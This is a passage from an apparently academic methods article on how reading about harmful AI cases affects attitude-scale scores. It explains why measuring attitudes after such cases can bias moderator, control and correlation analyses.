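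People who had read the critical text rated their future use of chatbots 9.3 points lower. Their willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription did not change detectably, nor did their preference between AI-enabled and traditional thermostats, fridges, washing machines and security cameras. The text had named ChatGPT as an example, which may be why the effect appeared for intended chatbot use but not for household appliances.

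The favourable text raised the environmental rating by 20.5 points but had no detectable effect on the rating for humanity. The critical text's wider effect could be due to its scope as well as its tone, since Brodeur and colleagues point out that it was about AI technologies more generally, while the favourable text was about energy use in buildings. The favourable text did, however, raise people's willingness to pay for a chatbot by 8.0 points. The researchers take this as a sign that people group very different technologies together as "AI", much as the participants in the benefits experiments did.

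An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), compared two ways of presenting AI to a nationally representative sample. People who read about AI as a source of social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. The experiment measured support by asking for opinions on developing, funding and banning AI, and these policy views could change without any change in how much people like AI. Adding pictures made no difference, even when they showed menacing AIs from films. If that still holds, illustrating a negative case with a sinister robot may not lower the scores any further.

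People may also react with distrust to AI news that isn't bad. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) compared reactions to AI and to other science in a US panel of randomly selected households and individuals. One group of 744 people read excerpts about AI in language, medicine and relationships, and another group of 747 read about non-AI advances in the same fields. The AI excerpts covered ChatGPT's language skills, software that detects cervical cancer, and chatbots as romantic partners, and none was chosen as an account of harm.

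Readers trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. According to Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary by the same researchers, the gap was widest for relationships and narrowest for medicine. It was associated mainly with fear for language, a lack of excitement for medicine, and a belief that the advance would do society little good for relationships. General-attitude scales try to measure almost the same components, which evidently don't all change together.

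This experiment compares trust in different advances, so it doesn't show that reading about AI made anyone's opinion worse. The texts also differ in more than the presence of AI. In the language field, for instance, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn to talk, and fondness for babies may have affected the second group's trust. If the control group in a study of harmful cases reads a science story with no AI in it, the comparison mixes the effect of the harm with the effect of reading about AI. A control story about an AI system that works normally, like the neutral version of the office assistant, avoids this.

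### How far the effect reaches

The next table gives the main results in standard deviations so that they can be compared. Figures marked "about" are estimated from published standard errors or p-values. The estimates for the energy text also assume that its five experimental groups were the same size.

| What people rated | What they had read | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| How immorally AIs in general would act (Manoli and colleagues, Study 2) | A malicious or an ordinary AI assistant | about 0.8 |
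| Whether a second agent would make errors (Longoni and colleagues, Study 2) | A failure by an algorithm or by a person | 0.55 |
| Whether AIs deserve moral concern (Manoli and colleagues, Study 2) | A malicious or an ordinary AI assistant | about 0.45 |
| AI's effect on humanity (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's energy use, or nothing | about 0.2 |
| AI's effect on one's own life or work (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's energy use, or nothing | about 0.1 |

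The first row shows that reading about a single case can change people's opinion of AIs in general, provided the question is about the same thing as the story. After a story about wrongdoing, people expect more wrongdoing from AIs. The last two rows show little effect when the question is about something else, such as how AI affects the reader's own life. The comparison is rough because the texts differ as well as the questions, and nobody has asked people who had read the same case all five questions.

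One harmful case bears on only a few GAAIS items, so reading about it will probably shift a subscale mean by closer to 0.2 standard deviations than 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.7 points, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is only 0.14 points on the five-point scale. The Negative subscale would probably shift more than the Positive one because it contains the items about errors and unethical use.

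Effects of this size are easy to miss. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. With 90 people per group, the difference would have to be about 0.42 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. So a small study that finds no change in general attitudes after negative cases does not show that the cases had no effect.

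The prediction is less certain for experiments that present several cases. People who read about the office assistant, the benefits algorithm or the energy text each received only one piece of bad news. Someone who reads about a biased hiring program, a dangerous chatbot and a faulty benefits system can't easily blame one careless contractor, so the combined effect on their opinion of AI could be larger. But the second and third cases could add very little if the first already confirmed the reader's suspicions. It would be simple to test this by randomly assigning people to read one, two or three cases before they answer the same scale.

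It is also unclear how long these effects last. Apart from the few recorded visits to the parenting chatbot, the experiments measured opinions in the same session as the reading. Manoli and colleagues recommend asking participants again weeks or months later. A drop of 0.2 standard deviations that disappeared within a week would matter little to a company worried about its reputation, but it would still distort a study that gives the attitude scale straight after participants read the cases.

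## Is a worse score after negative cases a changed attitude or a measurement artefact?

Suppose people who read about the biased hiring program average 2.9 on the Negative GAAIS, while those who read about the one that works as intended average 3.1. The averages don't show why reading about the biased program lowered the scores. The readers may have learned something about AI that they will still believe next month. They may also have been thinking only of that program, feeling gloomy, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

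These causes predict different things, so researchers can partly separate them.

| Cause | What happens to the reader | How long the drop lasts | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Beliefs about AI change | Weeks or longer, unless the reader forgets | More informative cases cause a larger drop |
| Temporary accessibility | The case comes to mind more easily than other examples of AI | It fades within days | The drop shrinks when people think of other examples too |
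| Changed referent | "AI" now means the system in the case | As long as the reader pictures that system | The drop disappears when the items name a different system |
| Mood | Everything looks worse | As long as the mood | Ratings of unrelated things fall too |
| Demand effect | The reader tries to help the researchers | As long as the reader connects the scale with the cases | The drop shrinks when the researchers hide their purpose |

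Of the possible causes of a worse score, only learning is clearly a change of attitude. Several causes can operate at once, and a single average can't show how much each contributed.

### Learning something or being reminded of it

People rarely search their memory for everything relevant to a question. They stop once enough has come to mind, so whatever they were just thinking about has a large influence on their answer. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, give an example from a survey about happiness. When respondents rated their life as a whole first and their marriage second, the two ratings correlated at 0.32. When they rated their marriage first, the correlation was 0.67. Answering the marriage question made them think of their marriage when they judged their life, though it gave them no new information. When questions about work and leisure also came before the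 life question, the correlation was only 0.43.

An account of AI harm can lower someone's rating of AI by reminding them of what they already knew. Someone who has known for years about biased hiring programs learns little from another description of one, but may still rate AI lower because the program is fresh in their mind. If the cases are real, researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they had already heard of them. Learning should lower scores mainly among those who hadn't, whereas a reminder could lower them in both groups.

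How much people should learn about AI from a negative case depends on the case. A program that misjudged one applicant is weak evidence about AI, while an audit that finds most of a system's decisions wrong is much stronger evidence. Three cases that researchers picked because they were failures show what can go wrong but give almost no evidence of how often it does.

The line between learning and being reminded isn't sharp. According to Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, people usually form such judgements on the spot instead of retrieving a stored rating, and information comes to mind more easily each time they use it. On this view, a baseline attitude is the rating someone gives based on what normally comes to mind about AI. It can be stable because much the same things may come to mind each time. If someone keeps thinking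 about a case, it eventually becomes one of the things that normally come to mind.

### When a bad case raises the rating

A negative case doesn't always lower opinion. Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, set out the inclusion/exclusion model to explain why the same information can move a judgement in either direction. To evaluate something, people need a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. If they include a bad example in the picture, their judgement gets worse (assimilation). If they exclude it, they may use it as part of the standard, which makes the thing they are judging look better by comparison (contrast).

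Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, tested the model on 32 German students who had no party preference. Half first had to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal similar to Watergate. All 32 then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 11 (very), how trustworthy they found politicians in general and three politicians who were not involved in the affair.

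| What students rated | Without the scandal question | After the scandal question |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in general, rated first | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three specific politicians, rated first | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Politicians in general, rated second | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Three specific politicians, rated second | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The scandal lowered trust in politicians in general when students rated them first, but raised it when students rated the three uninvolved politicians first. Students had apparently found those three fairly honest by comparison and applied that judgement to politicians in general. With only eight students behind each average, the sizes of these differences are very uncertain, and the rise in trust for the three politicians narrowly missed significance (p < 0.08). Still, AI studies could have the same problem. If participants read about a dangerous chatbot and then rate a harmless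 translation app, they may rate the app higher than usual, and may do the same for AI in general if they rate it next.

Two invented readers of the hiring case show how the model applies to AI. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats the mental picture as a simple average, which is cruder than the model itself. Both readers think of four AI products when they hear "AI", and would rate them 4, 4, 3 and 3 out of 5, an average of 3.5. Both would give the hiring program a 1.

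The first reader assumes that the program is typical of AI and averages its rating with the other four. The new average is 3.0, so her opinion of AI falls by half a point. If she had read about three such programs, the average would have fallen to 17 / 7, or about 2.4.

The second reader has learned that the company built the program in a week and ignored its own engineers. He considers it an exception and leaves it out of his picture of AI, which stays at 3.5. But he judges AI against four other technologies that he would rate 3 each, and the hiring program now joins them as an example of how bad technology can be. This lowers his standard from 3.0 to 2.6. AI was 0.5 above the standard and is now 0.9 above it, so he may rate it more favourably than he did before reading about the failure.

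Bless and Schwarz describe three reasons why people leave an example out. They may suspect that it came to mind for an irrelevant reason, consider it unrepresentative, or feel that they have already given their opinion of it. The last reason matters in studies that ask participants to judge each case before they rate AI in general. Having just said what they think of the hiring program, some may take the next question to be about AI apart from that program.

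Bless and Schwarz report an experiment showing that the effect of examples on a general rating depends on how the examples are labelled. Participants chose two television programmes from a list. Some had to choose "typically favorable" programmes and others "atypically favorable" ones, and both groups chose the same two. Further groups did the same for unfavourable programmes. When the label was "typically", people who had picked good programmes rated television in general higher than people who had picked bad ones, but when it was "atypically", they rated it lower.

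Nobody appears to have run this experiment with AI failures, though it would be easy to do. All participants could see the same failures, with half choosing the one most typical of AI and half the most unusual. The closest evidence comes from Longoni and colleagues, whose participants expected fewer errors from a second algorithm after learning that it had little in common with the first. That information weakened assimilation but didn't produce contrast.

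How much a case affects ratings also depends on what else people have in mind. Bless, Igou and colleagues, in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, found that an untrustworthy politician had less effect in both directions when participants also thought of other politicians. Someone who uses several AI tools every day has many other examples to draw on, so one bad case should affect their rating less than it would for someone who has only seen AI in films. A changed referent is the opposite extreme, where the case is the only example the reader has in mind, and the first reader's rating would be 1 instead of 3.0.

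### Bad mood and good manners

Unpleasant reading can make people more pessimistic about unrelated dangers. In the experiments in *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981), reading a short newspaper report of a tragic event raised people's estimates of how common many other dangers are. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for natural hazards as much as for murder.

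In the spillover experiments, people changed their answers most when a question repeated the theme of the story. This suggests that mood wasn't the main reason for lower AI scores, since it should affect answers about equally whatever the topic. Mood could still contribute to the smaller changes on other questions, especially emotional GAAIS items such as the one about shivering with discomfort. Researchers can check for this by including a few ratings unrelated to AI, such as the safety of bridges. They can also tell some participants beforehand that the texts may be depressing, since people rely less on a feeling once they attribute it to something other than what they are rating.

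Demand effects arise when participants guess what the researchers expect and try to provide it. Participants who read three accounts of AI wrongdoing and then see the statement "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" can easily guess the expected answer. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether people act on such guesses in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random selection of them what the study was meant to show. This made no detectable difference to the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis changed the results in only some of the experiments. However, this method can't detect demand effects in people who have already worked out the purpose, because telling them changes nothing.

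*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 psychology studies that deliberately hinted to participants which answer was expected. The hints moved answers in the expected direction by 0.21 standard deviations on average. In a new study, the effect could plausibly range from 0.89 standard deviations in the expected direction to 0.46 in the opposite direction, as some participants resist being steered.

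An average demand effect of 0.21 is small, but one negative case probably changes general attitudes by only about 0.2 too. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from recent evidence that the likely impact of demand is limited and that good design normally deals with it. That is reasonable for a large effect in a study with a well-hidden purpose, but demand remains a serious possibility when scores drop by 0.2 straight after three obviously negative cases.

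### When the case supplies the answer

Some GAAIS items cover the same things that negative cases describe. "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people" don't specify how many organisations or how often, so someone who has just read about one company doing so can accurately agree without thinking any worse of AI than before. "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" is about frequency, but a participant who has read about three failures in ten minutes may feel that this is a lot.

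This content overlap alone can produce a sizeable drop. Suppose the cases cover bias, mistakes and surveillance, and answers to the three matching items each worsen by one point, while the other five Negative items, including those about AI being sinister or dangerous, don't change. The subscale mean falls by 3/8 of a point, or about 0.38, which is 0.49 standard deviations if we use the standard deviation of 0.76 that Schepman and Rodway found. Most researchers would call that a medium-sized drop and might well report it as a worse general attitude to AI.

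Schepman and Rodway kept the errors item, despite its weak loading, partly so that researchers could analyse responses item by item in studies that use stories about AI fiascos. Because the item closely matches such stories, it is useful when reported separately, as a check on whether readers took in the point about errors. Averaging it with the other items makes a specific reaction look like a general one.

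The items also don't distinguish between AI and the companies that use it. In Schepman and Rodway's data, people who distrusted corporations scored less favourably on both subscales. A case in which managers ignore warnings could therefore lower the scores by making readers think worse of managers.

Attitudes may have changed even when the scale items overlap with the cases. Someone who learns from a case that companies use AI to watch their staff has learned something true and relevant. This learning should still be visible weeks later, and it may also make people who strongly trust AI less willing to use it. If scores change only on the matching items, and only on the day of the reading, the scale has mostly recorded what participants just read.

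### Opinions a few days later

An experiment by Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University separates these causes better than most. In February 2023, they recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them how much they supported algorithms replacing human officials in a range of public decisions. They included unrelated questions to disguise the subject.

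Three days later, the workers received an invitation to a paid task in which they would read eight comments by experts and rate how positive or negative each one was. Some workers got comments about AI, either seven negative and one positive or seven positive and one negative. The rest got comments about the future of fashion. All the workers chose the most persuasive comment and explained their choice. Four to seven days after the task, an apparently unconnected employer invited them to another survey, which repeated the questions about algorithms, and 1,502 workers completed it.

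Workers who had read mostly positive comments about AI were more supportive of algorithms than workers who had read about fashion, by 0.043 to 0.045 points on a standardised scale. This difference is more likely to be a few tenths of a standard deviation than 0.04 of one, because the published t-values imply much smaller standard errors than a sample of this size would give on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

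Learning is the best explanation for these results. Mood is an unlikely cause, because cheerful comments about fashion had no effect on support for algorithms, and comments about AI had no effect on opinions about gun checks or quotas for women on company boards. Participants are also unlikely to have answered to please the researchers, since the last survey seemed to come from someone else. Any effect of the comments being fresh in their minds should have largely faded after several days. However, explaining why a comment was persuasive may have fixed it in memory better than ordinary reading would.

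Negative comments had a weaker effect than positive ones, and the effect depended on workers' initial views. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) says that learning about risks such as racial bias "actively decreased support". This was true of workers who initially favoured algorithms, but those who were already sceptical hardly changed their views. Positive comments increased support in both groups.

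The effect of negative comments also depended on the decision. Among workers given negative comments, support for using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 8 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. Positive comments raised it by 12 points. Neither kind of comment changed opinions much on parole or restraining orders, for which support had been lowest from the start.

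Bad personal experience had no detectable effect on support for algorithms in public policy. Before the task, either an algorithm or a named member of staff had told some workers that they weren't suited to a better-paid job. Workers whose boss was an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, and some complained that it couldn't know them. Yet their support for such use was the same as everyone else's, both straight after the task and a few days later.

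This fits the inclusion/exclusion model if workers didn't see a program that assigns odd jobs as typical of programs that run public services. It also fits learning, because being turned down for a job isn't evidence that the algorithm was wrong. People who read about an AI failure learn that the system was at fault, which may be why reading about strangers can change more people's minds than being disappointed themselves.

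The experiment measured support for algorithms in public policy, which someone can oppose while finding AI useful and exciting. *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy (2023)*, the researchers' plan, also includes a question about whether the shift from human to algorithmic decisions would improve public services, but this too is narrower than a general attitude. The workers also read predictions by experts, not accounts of particular failures. The results make it plausible that a negative case could lower GAAIS scores for several days, particularly among people who like AI, but they don't show that it does.

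### Is an informed attitude a better one?

One can object that a baseline attitude deserves no special status, because people arrive at a study with opinions based on films, advertisements and that week's news. Someone who has read three accurate accounts of AI harming people knows more than before, and a researcher who treats the resulting score as contaminated seems to prefer the less informed answer. Margalit and Raviv regard their participants' openness to new information as good news for democratic oversight, and King's College London presents their results as an argument for public education about AI.

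This is a good reason to measure informed attitudes, but showing people three failures is a poor way to inform them. Someone who reads only about plane crashes may end up with a less accurate idea of how safe flying is, despite learning more about crashes. A fair sample of cases would include systems that work, in roughly their real proportion, or at least come with information on how often the failures occur. Real cases are also better than invented ones here, because a made-up story about a malicious chatbot can't make anyone better informed.

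Baseline and informed attitudes are useful for different purposes. A hospital that wants to know how patients will react to an AI receptionist next week needs the opinions they hold now. If it wants to know whether they would still accept the receptionist after hearing about its faults, it should tell them about the faults and then ask. Either score is legitimate if researchers state which one they are reporting. If participants averaged 2.7 after reading three accounts of AI failures, it would be wrong to report 2.7 as the public's average, even if every account was true, because most of the public hasn't read them.

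## What goes wrong in the analysis when the scale is given after the cases?

Researchers usually do more with participants' Negative GAAIS scores than average them. They may compare the scores between groups, control for them when testing another effect, split the sample by them, or correlate them with how much participants blamed the AI. If participants answered the scale after reading the cases, the score is a post-treatment measure, meaning that the reading may have changed it. Only some of these uses are still valid in that case.

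| Use of the score | Typical conclusion | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, compared between randomised groups | Reading about harmful AI lowered scores | Yes |
| Description of the sample | Our participants were wary of AI | Only for people who have just read the cases |
| Control variable | The cases affect trust even when attitude to AI is held constant | No |
| Moderator | The cases mainly affect people who already dislike AI | No |
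| Correlate of blame or trust ratings | Disliking AI makes people blame it more | No, the influence may run the other way |

### Comparing randomised groups

Researchers can safely compare the average scores of two groups if people were randomly assigned to read about either a harmful hiring program or an ordinary one. In this comparison, the scale should come after the reading because it measures the reading's possible effect.

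The comparison can still go wrong if researchers drop participants because of something that happened after the reading. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, count this among the common ways researchers distort their own results. One example is excluding people who fail the attention check in the GAAIS. If the harmful account is more gripping than the ordinary one, some careless readers who pass the check after the harmful account would have failed it after the ordinary one, so the remaining groups contain different kinds of people. This can happen even if the same share fails in both groups, so Montgomery and colleagues recommend placing all attention checks before the random assignment. People who drop out partway through a study can unbalance the groups in the same way.

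### Describing the sample

Suppose that everyone in a study reads three negative cases, and the Negative mean afterwards is 2.80. Schepman and Rodway found a mean of 3.10 and a standard deviation of 0.76, so the gap is

$$\frac{3.10 - 2.80}{0.76} \approx 0.39$$

standard deviations. It is tempting to report that the participants were more worried about AI than the British public. But Schepman and Rodway questioned different people, in 2021, and gave them the scale before anything else. The gap of 0.30 points is the sum of three unknown parts, due to the sample, the year and the cases.

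The cases could account for none of the gap, all of it, or more than all of it. The last would be true if they lowered scores by 0.40 points and the participants had started out 0.10 points more favourable than the 2021 sample. Recruiting more participants would make the 2.80 more precise but would not show how much of the gap the cases caused. The choice of published figure also matters. Schepman and Rodway's first study had a Negative mean of 2.93, so their two samples differ by 0.17 points, more than half the gap in this example.

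### Holding attitude constant

In another invented study, participants read about either the harmful or the ordinary hiring program, then complete the GAAIS and rate how much they would trust an AI receptionist. A reviewer wonders whether the trust ratings just reflect people's attitude to AI, so the researchers add the Negative score to their regression as a control variable. In effect, they are now comparing people in the two groups who have the same score.

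When the scale is given after the cases, people with the same score in different groups can have different baseline attitudes. Suppose the harmful account lowers everyone's score by 0.3 but has no effect on trust in the receptionist. Suppose also that trust is one point higher for each extra point of baseline attitude. Someone who scores 3.0 after reading the harmful account started at 3.3, while someone in the control group with the same score started at 3.0. The first person therefore trusts the receptionist 0.3 points more. A regression that controls for the score would show this difference as an effect of the harmful account, and the researchers would wrongly report that reading about harmful AI makes people trust AI more.

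Montgomery and colleagues produced an equally misleading result with real data. Their online participants, most of them Democrats, read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Learning this lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Participants then rated how liberal or conservative Eid was, and the researchers calculated how far each rating was from the participant's own position.

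When the researchers controlled for this distance, the effect of the endorsement shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. When they split the sample instead, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 among people who felt close to Eid and lower it by 0.46 among everyone else. Both figures are highly significant, but the first has the opposite sign to the real average effect.

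This happened because news of the endorsement made Eid seem more conservative, so the participants who still felt close to Eid after hearing it were more conservative too. They averaged 4.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.65 for those who felt close without hearing it. Comparing only the participants who felt close to Eid therefore meant comparing conservatives with centrists, even though the original groups were well matched.

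The general result has a simple form. If researchers compare only people with the same post-treatment score, then

$$\text{apparent effect} = \text{true effect} + b\,(\bar{u}_{\text{cases}} - \bar{u}_{\text{control}})$$

where *u* is some other trait that influences both the score and the outcome, such as distrust of large companies, *b* is the strength of its influence on the outcome, and the bars indicate averages among the people being compared. Randomisation makes the term in brackets zero on average for the complete groups. Selecting people by a score that the cases have changed undoes this. The error can be of any size and in either direction, and researchers can't simply correct for it, because they may never have measured *u*.

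The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments, published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. They found that 35 had controlled for a variable that the treatment could have affected, or used one to decide whom to include. In nine of those 35, the article's own results showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

Some researchers use mediation analysis, which controls for attitude, to estimate how much of the cases' effect on trust comes from worsening people's attitude to AI. This usually requires assuming that no unmeasured trait influences both attitude and trust. Randomly assigning the cases doesn't make that assumption true, because attitudes aren't randomly assigned.

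### Splitting readers into favourable and unfavourable

A moderator is a characteristic that changes how strongly a treatment affects people. Researchers might want to know, for example, whether negative cases have more effect on people who already dislike AI. In the following invented experiment, they use the post-treatment score to decide who already disliked AI.

Each group has 100 members, 50 favourable to AI at baseline and 50 unfavourable. All rate how much they blame an AI for a new accident. Favourable people give a 3 and unfavourable people a 5, whatever they have read, so the cases have no effect on blame. But the cases make 10 of the favourable people score as unfavourable on the attitude scale.

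| Score after reading | Control group | Group that read the cases | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 50 people, mean blame 3.00 | 40 people, mean blame 3.00 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | 50 people, mean blame 5.00 | 60 people, mean blame 4.67 | −0.33 |
| Everyone | 100 people, mean blame 4.00 | 100 people, mean blame 4.00 | 0 |

The 4.67 is the average of 50 ratings of 5 and 10 ratings of 3. Nobody's rating changed, but 10 people moved to another row of the table, so the researchers would wrongly conclude that reading about harmful AI makes people who dislike AI blame it less. The formula gives the same answer. Here *u* is 1 for people who were unfavourable at baseline and 0 for the rest, and *b* is 2. The averages of *u* in the unfavourable row are 50/60 and 1, so the error is 2 × (0.83 − 1), or −0.33.

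The bottom row is still correct because it compares the complete groups. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) confirms the general rule that measuring a moderator after the treatment leaves the average treatment effect intact. But researchers can no longer tell how the effect differs between people with different baseline attitudes, even if the moderator has the same distribution in both groups.

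A small change to the example illustrates that last point. Suppose that 10 unfavourable readers also start to score as favourable, perhaps because they consider the cases exceptional and think better of AI by comparison. Each group now has 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable scorers, so a check for differences in attitude finds none. Yet mean blame is 3.4 among the favourable scorers and 4.6 among the unfavourable ones, so the cases appear to raise blame by 0.4 among favourable scorers and lower it by 0.4 among unfavourable ones.

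Blackwell and colleagues also work out how much can still be learned from such data. Suppose that in the original example people answer yes or no to whether they blame the AI, and that all unfavourable people say yes and all favourable people say no. After reading the cases, 60 people score as unfavourable, and 10 of them say no. Two explanations fit these data. The 10 who say no may be the 10 whose scores changed, in which case the cases had no effect on blame. Or the 10 whose scores changed may be among those who say yes, in which case the cases raised blame by 20 percentage points among people who were favourable at baseline and lowered it by 20 points among those who were unfavourable.

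Even this range, from no difference between the two kinds of people to a difference of 40 percentage points, assumes that the cases never make anyone more favourable and that the control account changes nobody's score. Research on contrast effects gives reason to doubt the first assumption. Without any such assumptions, the possible values always run at least from −100 to +100 percentage points, so we can't tell from the data which kind of person the cases affect more.

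These are worst cases, and the actual bias may be small. Blackwell and colleagues cite an experiment by Albertson and Jessee in which asking the moderator questions before or after the treatment made little difference. But that experiment varied the wording of a question. Accounts of harmful AI are more likely to change people's answers because they bear directly on what a general-attitude scale measures.

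### Correlating attitude with blame for the same cases

Many studies have no control group. Everyone reads the same cases, rates how much the AI is to blame in each, and then completes the scale. Blaming the AI heavily may make people dislike AI, which would lower their Negative scores. Researchers who find that people with lower Negative scores assign more blame may then mistakenly conclude that disliking AI led people to blame it.

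This alone can produce a respectable correlation. Suppose that baseline attitude is unrelated to blame and has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but that each extra standard deviation of blame lowers a person's score by a further 0.3 points. The correlation between blame and the final score is then

$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx -0.39$$

although knowing someone's attitude beforehand would have been no help in predicting how much they would blame the AI. The error can also go the other way. If the cases mostly affect people who started out favourable, everyone ends up with similar scores, and a real link between baseline attitude and blame becomes harder to see.

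Trust ratings and any other judgements of the cases have the same problem. Randomly assigning people to different cases wouldn't solve it, because participants still decide for themselves how much blame to give.

### Why good reliability gives no protection

If everyone's answers drop by the same amount and nobody reaches the end of the scale, alpha doesn't change. Neither do the factor loadings or the score's correlations with other measures, because all of these depend on differences between people and not on the average. Yet articles often report a high alpha just before they use the score as a control or moderator, as if it showed that the score was fit for that purpose.

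If the cases affect some people more than others, alpha can even rise. The eight Negative GAAIS items had an alpha of 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.36 between items. Suppose that each item has a standard deviation of one point, and that the cases lower all eight answers by one point for a random half of the readers and leave the others unchanged. This shift has a variance of 0.25 and affects every item, so the average correlation becomes

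$$\frac{0.36 + 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \approx 0.49$$

and alpha rises to about 0.88. The scale looks more reliable because readers now also differ in how strongly they reacted to the cases, and all eight items reflect this difference. The score has become a more consistent measure of a mixture of attitude and reaction.

Alpha can fall instead if the cases mainly affect people who are favourable to AI, because readers' attitudes then become more alike. A difference in alpha between two randomised groups would therefore suggest that the cases affected people unevenly, but similar alphas don't show that the cases had no effect.

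### Is it enough to check that the groups don't differ?

Researchers who give the scale after the cases often compare scores between conditions and, if they find no significant difference, treat them as baseline attitudes. For example, in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), 710 people in the United States rated two paintings. The label on the first painting credited a human artist for some participants and AI for others, while the label on the second always credited a human artist. At the end of the survey, everyone answered four items adapted from the GAAIS (alpha = 0.77).

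People rated the second painting as more creative if the first had been labelled as AI-made (5.14 against 4.95 on a seven-point scale). This comparison is between randomised groups and doesn't depend on the attitude score. Horton and colleagues then used the score as a control variable, which didn't change the result, and as a moderator, which had no significant effect (p = 0.29). They concluded that the effect doesn't mainly come from a general distaste for AI. They justified using the score this way by reporting that attitudes "did not differ by condition", but didn't give the size of the difference or a confidence interval.

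With about 355 people in each condition, an observed difference of 0.14 standard deviations would not have been significant but would have been compatible with a true difference of nearly 0.3. If the labels had shifted attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations, the comparison would have missed it about one time in four. A large shift was also unlikely, because participants had only learned that an AI had made a painting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that attitudes would stay the same in studies where people read about AI causing harm.

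The study also found that people who felt anxious about AI gave AI-labelled art lower ratings. They may have been anxious before they saw the paintings, but a disappointing AI painting could also have made them less enthusiastic about AI, especially since one of the four items describes AI programs as "an exciting new tool for human artists".

An equivalence test is a better check because it requires evidence that the difference is small. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, so a small or noisy study can pass by failing to find one. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, for example 0.2 standard deviations. They then test whether they can rule out a true difference at least that large in either direction, which requires the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

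Small studies can't pass this test by accident. With 90 people per group, the interval extends about 0.25 on each side of the observed difference, so the study would fail even if the two observed means were identical. With 355 per group, it would pass only if the observed difference was below about 0.08. Researchers need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference.

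Even then, the result applies only to averages. If scores after the harmful cases are equivalent to scores after an ordinary account, researchers can be fairly confident that the harm in the cases didn't distort their description of the sample, but they still can't use the score as a moderator. In the example where 10 people moved in each direction, the moderator analysis was wrong even though the group averages were identical. Montgomery and colleagues point out that the bias is certain to disappear only if the treatment affected nobody's score, which no test of group averages can establish.

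### When did the attitude questions come?

Readers need to know when participants answered the attitude items to judge a moderator analysis, and articles don't always include this information. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, studied whether people would join public discussions of policy if AI helped run them. In February 2025, 1,850 people in Germany read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. For each person, AI tools performed three of the tasks and human moderators the other three. People were less willing to take part when AI did the work, by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The share who leaned towards taking part fell from 47% to 40%.

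Respondents also rated five statements about AI's benefits to society and five about its risks, such as losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions. Respondents who saw more risk penalized AI more. The preprint's estimates imply a penalty of about 0.46 for someone whose perceived risk is one standard deviation above average, and 0.13 for someone one standard deviation below, if their other attitudes are average. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call these attitudes "prior", but neither the preprint nor its supplement states whether respondents rated the statements before or after reading about the tasks. The supplement refers readers to the preregistration for the full German questionnaire.

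The order matters less here than in the invented experiment on blame, because every respondent judged both AI and human tasks. The people who see high risk are therefore the same in both conditions, even if attitudes were measured last. The order doesn't affect the average penalty of 0.30 either. But if the attitude questions came last, people who disliked the idea of AI running a discussion may have rated AI as riskier for that reason, and the experiment would have created part of the link between perceived risk and the penalty. Reading about the tasks can't have influenced the attitude answers if those questions came first.

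## When should the scale be given, and which designs solve the problem?

If participants complete the scale before the cases, the cases can't change their scores, but the scale may change how they respond to the cases. Someone who has just been asked whether AI is dangerous and sinister may read about a biased hiring program more critically (priming). Participants who complete the scale again afterwards may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. Most of the evidence on how much these effects matter comes from political science.

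### How much does asking first change the results?

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared asking the same question before and after a treatment with asking it only afterwards. Across six studies, asking twice tended to give the same results, and the estimates were much more precise. Researchers had once avoided asking twice because they feared it would distort the effect.

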